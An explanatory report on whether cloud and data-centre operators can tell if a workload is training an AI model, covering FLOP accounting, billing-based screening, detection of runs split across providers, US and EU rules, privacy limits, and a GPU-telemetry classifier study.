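# Can infrastructure operators verify what kind of training a workload performs?

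## What an operator would have to tell apart, and what it can see

Large AI models run on clusters of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres. An infrastructure operator runs these machines and may be a cloud company, a data-centre owner, or the cluster team inside an AI lab. Many operators rent machines to customers, called tenants, who control the software on them. Workload verification means checking what a job on these machines does, above all whether it trains a model, how large the training is and what the model learns. The verifier may be the operator, an auditor or a government.

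Governments have wanted this mainly because of reporting rules. Under an order it rescinded in January 2025, the United States required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single additions and multiplications used to measure a run) (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk (Paul, Weiss law-firm memo, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*). Regulators have to take the developer's word unless somebody else can check it, and the same would be true under the 2026 proposals to pace AI development. Another worry is that anyone with a few chips can retrain a model with downloadable weights for misuse. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues,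 2025) lists both classifying workloads and designing models that resist malicious modification as unsolved problems.

### One training step

A language model is a long series of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are its weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. The model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token, then measures the error. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers from that error and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. In the optimiser update, it shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. When many chips share the job, they must pool their gradients before the update.

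Inference runs a finished model, using only the forward pass and leaving the weights unchanged. A serving system first reads the whole prompt (prefill) and then produces the answer one token at a time (decode).

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass adds about 4N, because it needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient of the weights, and the other computes the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, while inference, which runs only the forward pass, takes about 2ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this rule, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*,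 derives it matrix by matrix.

The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. In one example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. D counts a token each time it is used in training. Another model in the guidelines was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission sets D to 10 trillion.

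The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in its context. How To Scale Your Model estimates that this exceeds the rest of the computation only when the context is longer than about eight times the model's internal width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a large model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N should include only the parameters that the token uses. Developers often recompute intermediate results in the backward pass to save memory. The chips do this extra work, but the European Commission lets developers leave it out, so a count taken at the chip can exceed the count in a developer's report even when neither has been falsified.

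An operator usually knows neither N nor D, but it can estimate the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed in use. This total does not identify the type of workload, since the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP in the Commission's example would also be enough for inference with the same model on 9.9 trillion tokens. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates "compute accounting" (estimating how much computing a customer has used) from "workload classification" (trying to establish what it was for). Accounting alone gives an upper limit on the training that could have taken place.

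An operator has to classify workloads by the pattern of the work. Training keeps gradients, optimiser data and many intermediate results in memory. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* how a large training run also alternates, about once a second, between computing at high power and exchanging gradients at lower power. A serving system has no comparably steady cycle, because requests enter and leave its batch at every step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that, on a single GPU, the optimiser update made training particularly easy to recognise in the supply current.

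### Kinds of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less data and compute. If the developer updates every weight (full fine-tuning), each step involves the same operations as a pretraining step on the same model. The main difference is the number of training tokens, D. Fine-tuning the 3.8-billion-parameter model above on ten million tokens would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/330,000 of its pretraining compute.

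Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. The developer freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns and the thin matrices have rank r, the number of trainable parameters falls from d_out × d_in to r(d_out + d_in), as *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) sets out. A square matrix of width 4,096 at rank 16 then has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

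The saving in arithmetic is much smaller. Text still has to pass through the whole model, and gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which by the count above reduces the arithmetic from 6ND to roughly 4ND. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) says LoRA substantially reduces computation, while *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that the adapters add operations. Both can be right, because the adapters' extra work is small compared with the gradient calculations they make unnecessary. It matters more to a verifier that LoRA shrinks the optimiser update and the gradient traffic between chips, which are two of the best signs that a job is training at all.

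Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify. The model generates answers to a set of tasks, a checker or another model scores them, and a training step then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 49% of the time in an average step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. Earlier measurements they cite range from about 70% to over 90%. Generation uses the same software engines as commercial serving.

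In at least some projects, reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition at the end of training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports using 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined. For the smaller model, a typical step of that stage took 462 seconds, including 373 seconds of generating text.

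Some systems also divide the loop between machines. According to *ReFlow* (2026), developers increasingly run generation and weight updates in parallel on separate pools of hardware. An operator that looked only at the generating pool would see inference, even though the job as a whole was training. When developers count training compute, the European Commission tells them to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the forward passes that produce non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they discard. On that reading, the generation in reinforcement learning is training compute, even if the hardware running it performs only inference.

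A safety-removal run is fine-tuning whose purpose or effect is to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. It may use full fine-tuning, LoRA or reinforcement learning. Its arithmetic need not be unusual, because the operations depend on the shape of the model and the length of the text, and hardly at all on what the text is about.

### Three questions

So "what kind of training is this?" is really three questions, and an operator may be able to answer one without the others.

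Rahman and Tajdari treat whether a workload is training at all as the fundamental yes-or-no question for governance. Some workloads are hard to classify this way because one chip can run both training and inference. The experiments in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include jobs that alternate between the two and jobs that keep both resident on one GPU, with training making up a quarter, a half or three quarters of the work.

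An operator would have to identify the stage and size of training mostly from the scale of the workload. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier pretraining run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilisation, with little traffic to the outside internet. These features help identify pretraining, but reinforcement learning makes them less distinct, since some chips sit idle while the longest answers finish and a model that practises with tools may wait on outside systems. Smaller runs provide less evidence. A short pretraining experiment and a full fine-tune can look alike, because they differ mainly in whether the weights were random or already trained at the start.

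A safety-removal run differs from a fine-tune on customer-service transcripts only in what the model is being taught. The evidence for that is in the training data, the code that scores the answers, or the finished model's behaviour. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that cloud companies could likely recognise large-scale pretraining and inference using information they mostly already have, but could not verify details such as the training data without direct access to a customer's code and data.

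### Who checks whom

The answers also depend on who is trying to hide the work. In the simpler case, an operator checks a tenant. The tenant chooses the programs and can disguise them, for instance by mixing training with inference or by splitting one run across several cloud companies. But the operator controls the hardware, the host system and the software that shares machines among customers, so the tenant cannot easily alter the measurements except by changing the work it runs.

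In the other setting, an outside verifier checks an operator that controls the hardware, as when a government checks a lab with its own data centre or one state checks another under a treaty. Here the operator can rewrite the logs, turn off the monitoring or supply invented readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results for this setting depend on protected chips that prevent the operator from tampering with the counters or feeding false ones to the monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that no undeclared work is going on, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. The first check would not reveal a run on chips that the verifier does not know about.

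The same kind of evidence is worth very different amounts in the two settings.

| Evidence | Operator checking a tenant | Outside verifier checking an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Account and scheduler records | Already on file: customer, chips, hours, cluster layout | The operator's own claim, which needs a second source |
| Chip counters | Readable on many systems; less informative on shared GPUs | Open to forgery unless the hardware protects them |
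| Network traffic | Volume and timing between machines and to the internet | Needs taps outside the operator's control |
| Power | Readings from chips, machines and racks | Needs the verifier's own probe or meter |
| Code and data | Visible in managed services, normally off limits on rented machines | Needs inspection rights or hardware-signed statements |

Billing records are the most reliable of these for an operator. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already collect them and that customers can hardly falsify the hardware and hours in them. Names and addresses are easier to fake. Rahman and Tajdari use nine chip counters, read once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Their main privacy advantage is that they contain none of the tenant's text or weights. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs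 for AI Governance* (2026) describes how, when several tenants share a GPU, the sharing software can hide low-level readings and make it hard to attribute the work to any one of them.

Network traffic is informative because chips that train together have to exchange gradients, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference to restrict training by limiting bandwidth. A verifier could let a group of, say, 128 chips keep fast connections to each other but only a very slow link to everything else. That link could carry answers but would be far too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. They prefer this approach partly because they expect it to be difficult to classify workloads from power and similar signals when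 the opponent is a state.

Code and data are the most revealing evidence, but also the most intrusive to inspect. Cloud companies by design do not inspect the code or data on machines they rent out. In a managed fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the operator runs the training, so the operator can read the examples and test the resulting model. A customer can avoid that scrutiny by renting bare machines and fine-tuning a downloaded model on them.

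### Detection rates and false alarms

A test's detection rate is the share of the runs a verifier wants to catch that the test flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of permitted work that it wrongly flags. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each workload a probability of being training, and the user chooses the probability at which it raises an alarm. Lowering that threshold raises both rates. A regulator searching for covert training might choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably choose a higher one to avoid troubling legitimate customers.

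When violations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 jobs, ten of them hidden training runs, with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will catch about ten hidden runs and flag about a hundred legitimate jobs, so roughly one alarm in eleven is correct. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

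The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on the unit of observation. A 1% rate for each five-minute window produces about three false alarms a day at a site doing nothing wrong, which is why Kimpson and colleagues give separate figures for single windows and for a full day's observation. A detection rate holds only for the kind of runs researchers measured it on. A tenant with something to hide will look for an evasion strategy that the classifier wasn't trained on, so Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, each withhold one strategy at a time from the training data and test the classifier on it.

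## Cloud account and cluster records as a test for large training runs

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies use their billing and cluster records to find the few customers who could be training a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best existing models. The companies would then look more closely at only those customers. The proposal draws on six interviews with commercial providers and on the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Heim and colleagues did not build or test it.

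A provider would first list the hardware configurations it rents out that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. The list could be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of machine. The provider would then run or simulate known workloads on each configuration, record the readings, and use these labelled examples to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who wanted a listed configuration would then have to prove their identity and declare what they intended to run. The provider would check each declaration against an automatic classification of the workload and investigate further when the classification was uncertain.

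The scheme filters by size first, so most customers would notice nothing, but it would also miss a small run, no matter how dangerous the resulting model was.

### From a bill to an estimate of compute

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from the number of chips and hours on the bill and the manufacturer's peak speed, but it has to assume a utilisation, the share of that speed the chips actually achieved. Heim and colleagues call this estimate a theoretical compute budget. If the provider can read the chips' counts of executed instructions or measure their memory traffic, it can calculate an empirical budget instead.

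Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation the estimate is

10,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a third of the former US threshold of 10²⁶. The customer would pass the EU's threshold after about 29 days.

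The 40% utilisation figure is a plausible average, so 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is an estimate, not a ceiling. Assuming full utilisation gives a ceiling of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider could rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from the bill alone, provided that the customer used 16-bit arithmetic. But some developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. That raises the ceiling to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the provider can no longer rule out the run from the bill alone.

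Small differences in these assumptions can greatly change the number of chips a screening rule should look for. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. But at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so roughly 38,000 chips would be enough. A regulator that screened only for rentals of at least 60,000 chips would miss some customers who could reach 10²⁶.

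Now suppose that another customer fully fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. By the 6ND rule this takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about three hours' work for one H100 at 40% utilisation. The weights, gradients and optimiser data would not fit in one chip's memory, so the customer would more likely use sixteen chips for about eleven minutes. With LoRA, which needs roughly 4ND, the total falls to just under two GPU-hours.

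| Job or threshold | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tune, 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 |
| Full fine-tune, same model and data | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million |
| Rental of 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 21.6 million |
| Former US threshold | 10²⁶ | 69 million |

An operator can use rental records to identify customers who had enough computing power for a frontier pretraining run. It cannot tell from those records whether they used it for training, or distinguish a three-hour fine-tune from any other three-hour job, such as a student exercise or a chatbot test. A safety-removal run of that size would appear as an ordinary entry on the bill. It would have no separate entry if it ran inside the larger rental, because it would take up about one part in seven million of the total.

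### Cluster features and customer declarations

To learn what a large customer is doing, the provider has to look at how the machines work together. The network layout is a useful start, because two machines with no fast connection between them can hardly take part in the same tightly coupled training run. Traffic between machines also follows recognisable patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the model and the data. Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so they can check whether machines elsewhere are taking part. Heim and colleagues add that low-precision numbers help distinguish AI from most scientific computing. Power readings also help, although power use is not simply proportional to the amount of computation.

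The customer's declaration gives the provider a specific claim to test. If the customer declares several small models, the provider can check whether the machines worked in separate groups or at separate times. It can also ask for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual payment. If the law made a false declaration an offence, a regulator could act on it without having to prove exactly what the customer trained.

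Heim and colleagues had little direct evidence that automatic classification would work at the frontier. The best classifiers they cite reached about 95% accuracy, but researchers had tested them mostly on their own workloads, which used more uniform software than real customers' workloads and ran on only a few kinds of hardware. The patterns these classifiers detect also depend on current model designs and training methods, so a provider would have to retrain its classifier as these changed.

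A customer might also disguise a run by changing how it computes or communicates. Heim and colleagues expect this to reduce efficiency, perhaps by enough to deter people when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. At an assumed price of two dollars per H100-hour, the 90-day rental above costs about $43 million, and a disguise that lengthened it by a fifth would add roughly $9 million. That might deter a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, but probably not a state or a company legally barred from training at all.

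The scheme is weakest where the developer and the provider are the same firm or close partners. Heim and colleagues note that both then benefit from fast AI development and have a reason to agree on a false report. They suggest whistleblower protection, direct inspections and possibly licences for providers. They also want internal users to count as customers, so that a technology company could not avoid the rules by calling a training run internal.

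### Splitting a run across accounts or providers

A threshold on the size of a run gives developers a reason to divide it. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where a customer splits a large payment to stay below the amount a bank has to report. A single cloud company can fairly easily look for divided runs across its own data centres, but when several companies each host one part of a run, none of them can see all of it.

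Heim and colleagues argue that there are too few large providers for it to be practical to stay below a threshold by splitting a run among them. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold lies just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would have to split the work among more than ten providers and would struggle to find that many with enough chips. The argument is sound for a run far above the threshold but much weaker for one only slightly above it. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly between two providers and keep each half below the threshold.

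Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect training runs that a developer divides into successive stages, spreads over several accounts at once, or disguises as other work. They aim to slow covert training rather than make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, and count the method as successful if it forces the developer to take three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

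The provider first makes a deliberately crude classification of each job based on its total compute, its compute per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if all three exceed their thresholds or if the customer has declared it as training. It counts as potential training if only one or two exceed their thresholds, and the provider dismisses it only if all three are low. For total compute, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the former US limit, so that the provider can detect the parts of a divided run before anyone adds them together.

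The provider or a central body then adds up suspicious jobs that follow one another, or that run at the same time while exchanging large amounts of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within about three to four years, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

The test for speed can catch a developer that moves a training run from one provider to the next. Moving keeps the total computation at each provider low, but the developer still needs a large cluster at each one to finish in time. The test would also flag many customers that are not training frontier models. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes an average speed of about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which some 2,600 H100s deliver at 40% utilisation. Clusters of that size are no longer unusual, and many of them serve models to the public. Seferis and Fist accept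 the extra false alarms on the grounds that few companies can afford frontier training and a missed run could do great harm. Inspectors would therefore still have to separate training from inference case by case.

They also argue that disguising a training run can only add activity, not reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. This is convincing for compute and speed but less certain for bandwidth, because researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, from 2023 and 2024, separate groups of chips exchanged updates about 500 times less often than in standard training, with similar results. Those experiments used models with 100 million to one billion parameters and four servers with eight H100s each, far below frontier scale.

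Seferis and Fist expect even this reduced traffic to stand out at the frontier because it would be large and come at regular intervals. A rough calculation only partly supports this. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form. If two clusters exchanged that much every 500 steps, at ten seconds per step, the traffic would average about 28 megabytes per second. Plenty of ordinary cloud customers send and receive that much, so a provider would have to rely on the regular timing or find matching traffic in another provider's records.

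Seferis and Fist say the method would fail if a developer could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there would be hardly any traffic to find. Researchers have tried this with the separate parts, or experts, of small mixture-of-experts models. If it worked for frontier models, Seferis and Fist think verifiers might need statements signed by the hardware instead. They also concede that the method offers no protection against someone who uses little compute to remove the safety training from a downloadable model. Their case rests on argument, since they did not test the algorithms on real or simulated cloud records.

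Each provider would have to verify its customers, keep compute and traffic records for every large job, and report those jobs to the other providers or to a central body, which is considerably more than providers do now. Seferis and Fist consider this technically easy because most of the data already exists. They think the main difficulty is political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part.

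### The rules that would use such a test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which contained the 10²⁶ reporting rule, was the closest thing to a legal mandate for the scheme. It required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at peak speed). It also directed the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2026).

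By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce agency that runs export controls, had drafted a rule for cloud companies. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require US providers to identify their foreign customers and keep records on them. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law-firm briefing, explains that a provider would also have to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge would include awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and officials could infer it if a provider deliberately avoided finding out.

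The draft did not say how large a "large AI model" was. The Secretary of Commerce would set the technical limits later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the identification requirement. It shared the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American cloud services, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The draft covered both foreign attackers who rent a single server under a false name and companies that rent 10,000 GPUs, which are very different targets.

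BIS does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026. The identification part still has a legal basis. It implements Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, and the Federal Register notice of March 2026 lists that order among the measures under a continuing national emergency. The part about reporting AI training has a weaker legal basis because it came from the order that the government revoked.

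US export controls, by contrast, have become stricter. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that companies may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if they know that the provider will use the chips to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who provide services that support such training may also need a licence.

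This guidance has no FLOP threshold. BIS defines training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while an optimisation algorithm improves its performance. That clearly covers pretraining, but it is unclear whether it covers a small fine-tune. BIS also used scale to identify possible training sites. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* reports that BIS's accompanying guidance singled out data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. Ten megawatts would power almost 8,000 H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

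A cloud company's legal risk depends on whether it had "knowledge" of a violation. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in its *Trade Compliance Flash*, interprets the statement as putting cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers may be training such models, which could let BIS treat a provider as having known of a violation. Providers therefore have good reason to look at rental size and cluster behaviour, even though no rule requires them to classify workloads.

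The statement left a gap because BIS did not regard selling cloud computing as an export. The *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July.

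BIS then issued an interim final rule without waiting for the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and attaches the licence requirement to the chips instead of the cloud service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

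This threshold is much lower than the earlier ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

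A provider can mostly apply this rule without classifying workloads, because the rule depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it gets. Although BIS wants to hinder the training of advanced models, the rule covers a customer above the limit even if it runs only inference. The one exception is that the licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. Companies train those on GPUs too, so a provider that relies on the exception may have to show that a cluster trains a recommender and not a language model, which takes more than distinguishing training from inference.

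In the EU, the duties fall on the model's developer. Alongside the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. As a rough guide, such a company takes on a provider's obligations for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, and the original model poses systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

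Suppose a developer pretrained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for full fine-tuning on five trillion tokens. That would take about 1.5 million H100-hours, a rental that a cloud company could easily notice. But the company could not tell from its bills whether the customer had modified an existing model or started a new one, so it would not know which rule applied. The 10-million-token fine-tune is smaller than the one-third threshold by a factor of 500,000. The EU rule therefore exempts nearly all of the fine-tuning that a cloud company could not detect from its records.

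### What contracts and privacy law allow

A cloud provider cannot simply look inside a customer's files to settle a doubtful case. According to Heim and colleagues, the usual terms allow providers to access customer data without permission only when they need to keep the service running or the law compels them. Many providers also audit their employees' access to this data. Billing data and network volumes are easier to use, but a provider that uses them for oversight should say so clearly in its terms of service.

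Readings from the individual chips are harder to justify. Heim and colleagues note that collecting detailed performance counters for a single customer would be unusual, and that some of this information could expose details of the customer's data. The provider may also be unable to take these readings on a "bare metal" rental, where the customer installs all the software on the machine and the provider controls little more than the network. Commercial secrecy is another concern, because several of the largest cloud companies develop models that compete with their customers' and would benefit from knowing the size and timing of a rival's next training run.

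Data-protection law hinders a narrow scheme less than a broad one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects living people and places few limits on information about companies. Nearly all customers who rent frontier clusters are companies, so a provider could examine them closely while processing little personal data. A requirement to identify every foreign customer, as in the 2024 US proposal, would cover many individuals.

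Reports that cross borders also raise concerns about privacy and foreign intelligence. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on data transfers between the EU and the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Customers may also fear that a foreign government will use the scheme for intelligence. To reduce both problems, Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers report to the government of the customer's country, which would then share some information with the United States. They also suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and keep the rest of the records to themselves.

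That restraint conflicts with the search for divided runs, which works only if providers share information about jobs that do not look suspicious on their own. Competing companies that exchange customer data may also face antitrust problems. Seferis and Fist propose that providers replace customers' names with identifiers, but every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same company, so somebody would have to keep a list linking identifiers to names. There are so few frontier developers that a job's size and starting date might still reveal the customer.

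BIS export-control rules forbid companies to "self-blind", that is, to avoid learning facts that would trigger a licence requirement. A promise not to read a customer's data is therefore unlikely to excuse a cloud company that ignores warning signs in its own account records.

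## GPU telemetry as a test for hidden training

Account records can show which customers have enough chips for a large training run, but seldom whether they used them for one. Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from readings that GPUs already produce. They argue that Seferis and Fist's search for divided runs fails if a provider cannot recognise training on its own machines. An international agreement that restricts training but allows inference would also need a way to tell them apart. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers lists the institute's own proposed agreement among those that would restrict training.

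### Nine counters and 166 features

The readings come from the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), Nvidia's software for monitoring its GPUs. They are available on every generation since Pascal (2016), and collecting them does not measurably slow the workload. Once a second, the monitor reads how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, the core and memory clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine.

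A training step can take a second or less, so readings at this rate cannot capture every step. The classifier instead uses slower patterns over windows of 5 to 60 seconds, with 30 seconds used for the main results. For each window, the software calculates 166 features, of which 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure how closely power, utilisation and memory use resemble their values a few seconds earlier, whether power rises and falls in a regular cycle, how quickly memory use levels off, and how often the GPU goes idle.

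A random forest then classifies the window. Its 400 decision trees each apply a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines their results into a probability that the workload is training. The forest was right 98.2% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, but it was right only 89.8% of the time. Combinations of features therefore seem to indicate training better than any single feature does.

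The classifier proposed for deployment has two stages. The first uses all the features to separate AI from other work. The second separates training from inference and leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Omitting these keeps the classifier from associating training with the particular models and GPUs in its data, and prevents someone from hiding training simply by matching the typical power draw of inference.

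A simpler test would use arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured this for 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, or 35%, the value fell within the range they had found for training. These included image recognition with large batches and language models processing prompts. Arithmetic intensity alone would therefore produce many false alarms, so the classifier looks at how the readings change over time.

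### The corpus and the headline result

The data comes from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Rahman and Tajdari report 162 distinct workloads, but their breakdown by category adds up to 149.

| Label in the corpus | Runs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 | 180 supervised training runs, including some fine-tuning; 224 runs spread over several GPUs; 42 LoRA runs |
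| Training, disguised | 421 | 20 families of evasion strategy |
| Inference | 352 | 264 with language models, 49 with image classifiers, 39 with speech, image-generation and other models |
| Other work | 185 | 65 scientific computing, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 graphics and video, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous |

On the pooled corpus, the classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, with a recall (detection rate) of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included most of the disguised ones, although Rahman and Tajdari introduce these figures as a baseline without adversaries.

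They obtained the figures by cross-validation, splitting the runs into five groups and testing the classifier on each group after fitting it on the other four. No run was used for both fitting and testing in the same round, but workloads averaged about nine runs each, so the classifier had probably been fitted on other runs of most programs in the test. When they withheld all runs of one undisguised workload at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%. The small drop suggests the classifier does more than recognise particular programs.

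The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, provided it had data from enough other chips. When it was fitted on eight of the nine GPU models and tested on the remaining one, it was more than 99% accurate every time. With data from only one data-centre GPU, its accuracy exceeded 90% on the others, but with data from only one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. A cloud company would therefore want examples from several kinds of data-centre chip, though it might not need new examples for every GPU model it buys.

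The corpus is much more uniform than the workloads on a commercial cloud. The runs lasted less than three minutes on average, whereas a real training job may run for hours or months, with pauses for saving checkpoints and repairing faults. No run used more than one server or eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, data processing or predictive analytics. The first omission is the most serious, because serving many users is probably the most common kind of inference in an AI data centre. These results don't show whether the 3.06% false-positive rate would hold for such workloads.

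### One class for every kind of training

The classifier has a single class for training, which includes a small image-recognition model learning from scratch, a fine-tune of the older language model BERT, a 70-billion-parameter model spread over several GPUs, and a LoRA run. The 98.2% result therefore measures only how well the classifier detects whether a workload is training. It is not evidence that the counters can distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning, or a safety-removal run from any other fine-tune.

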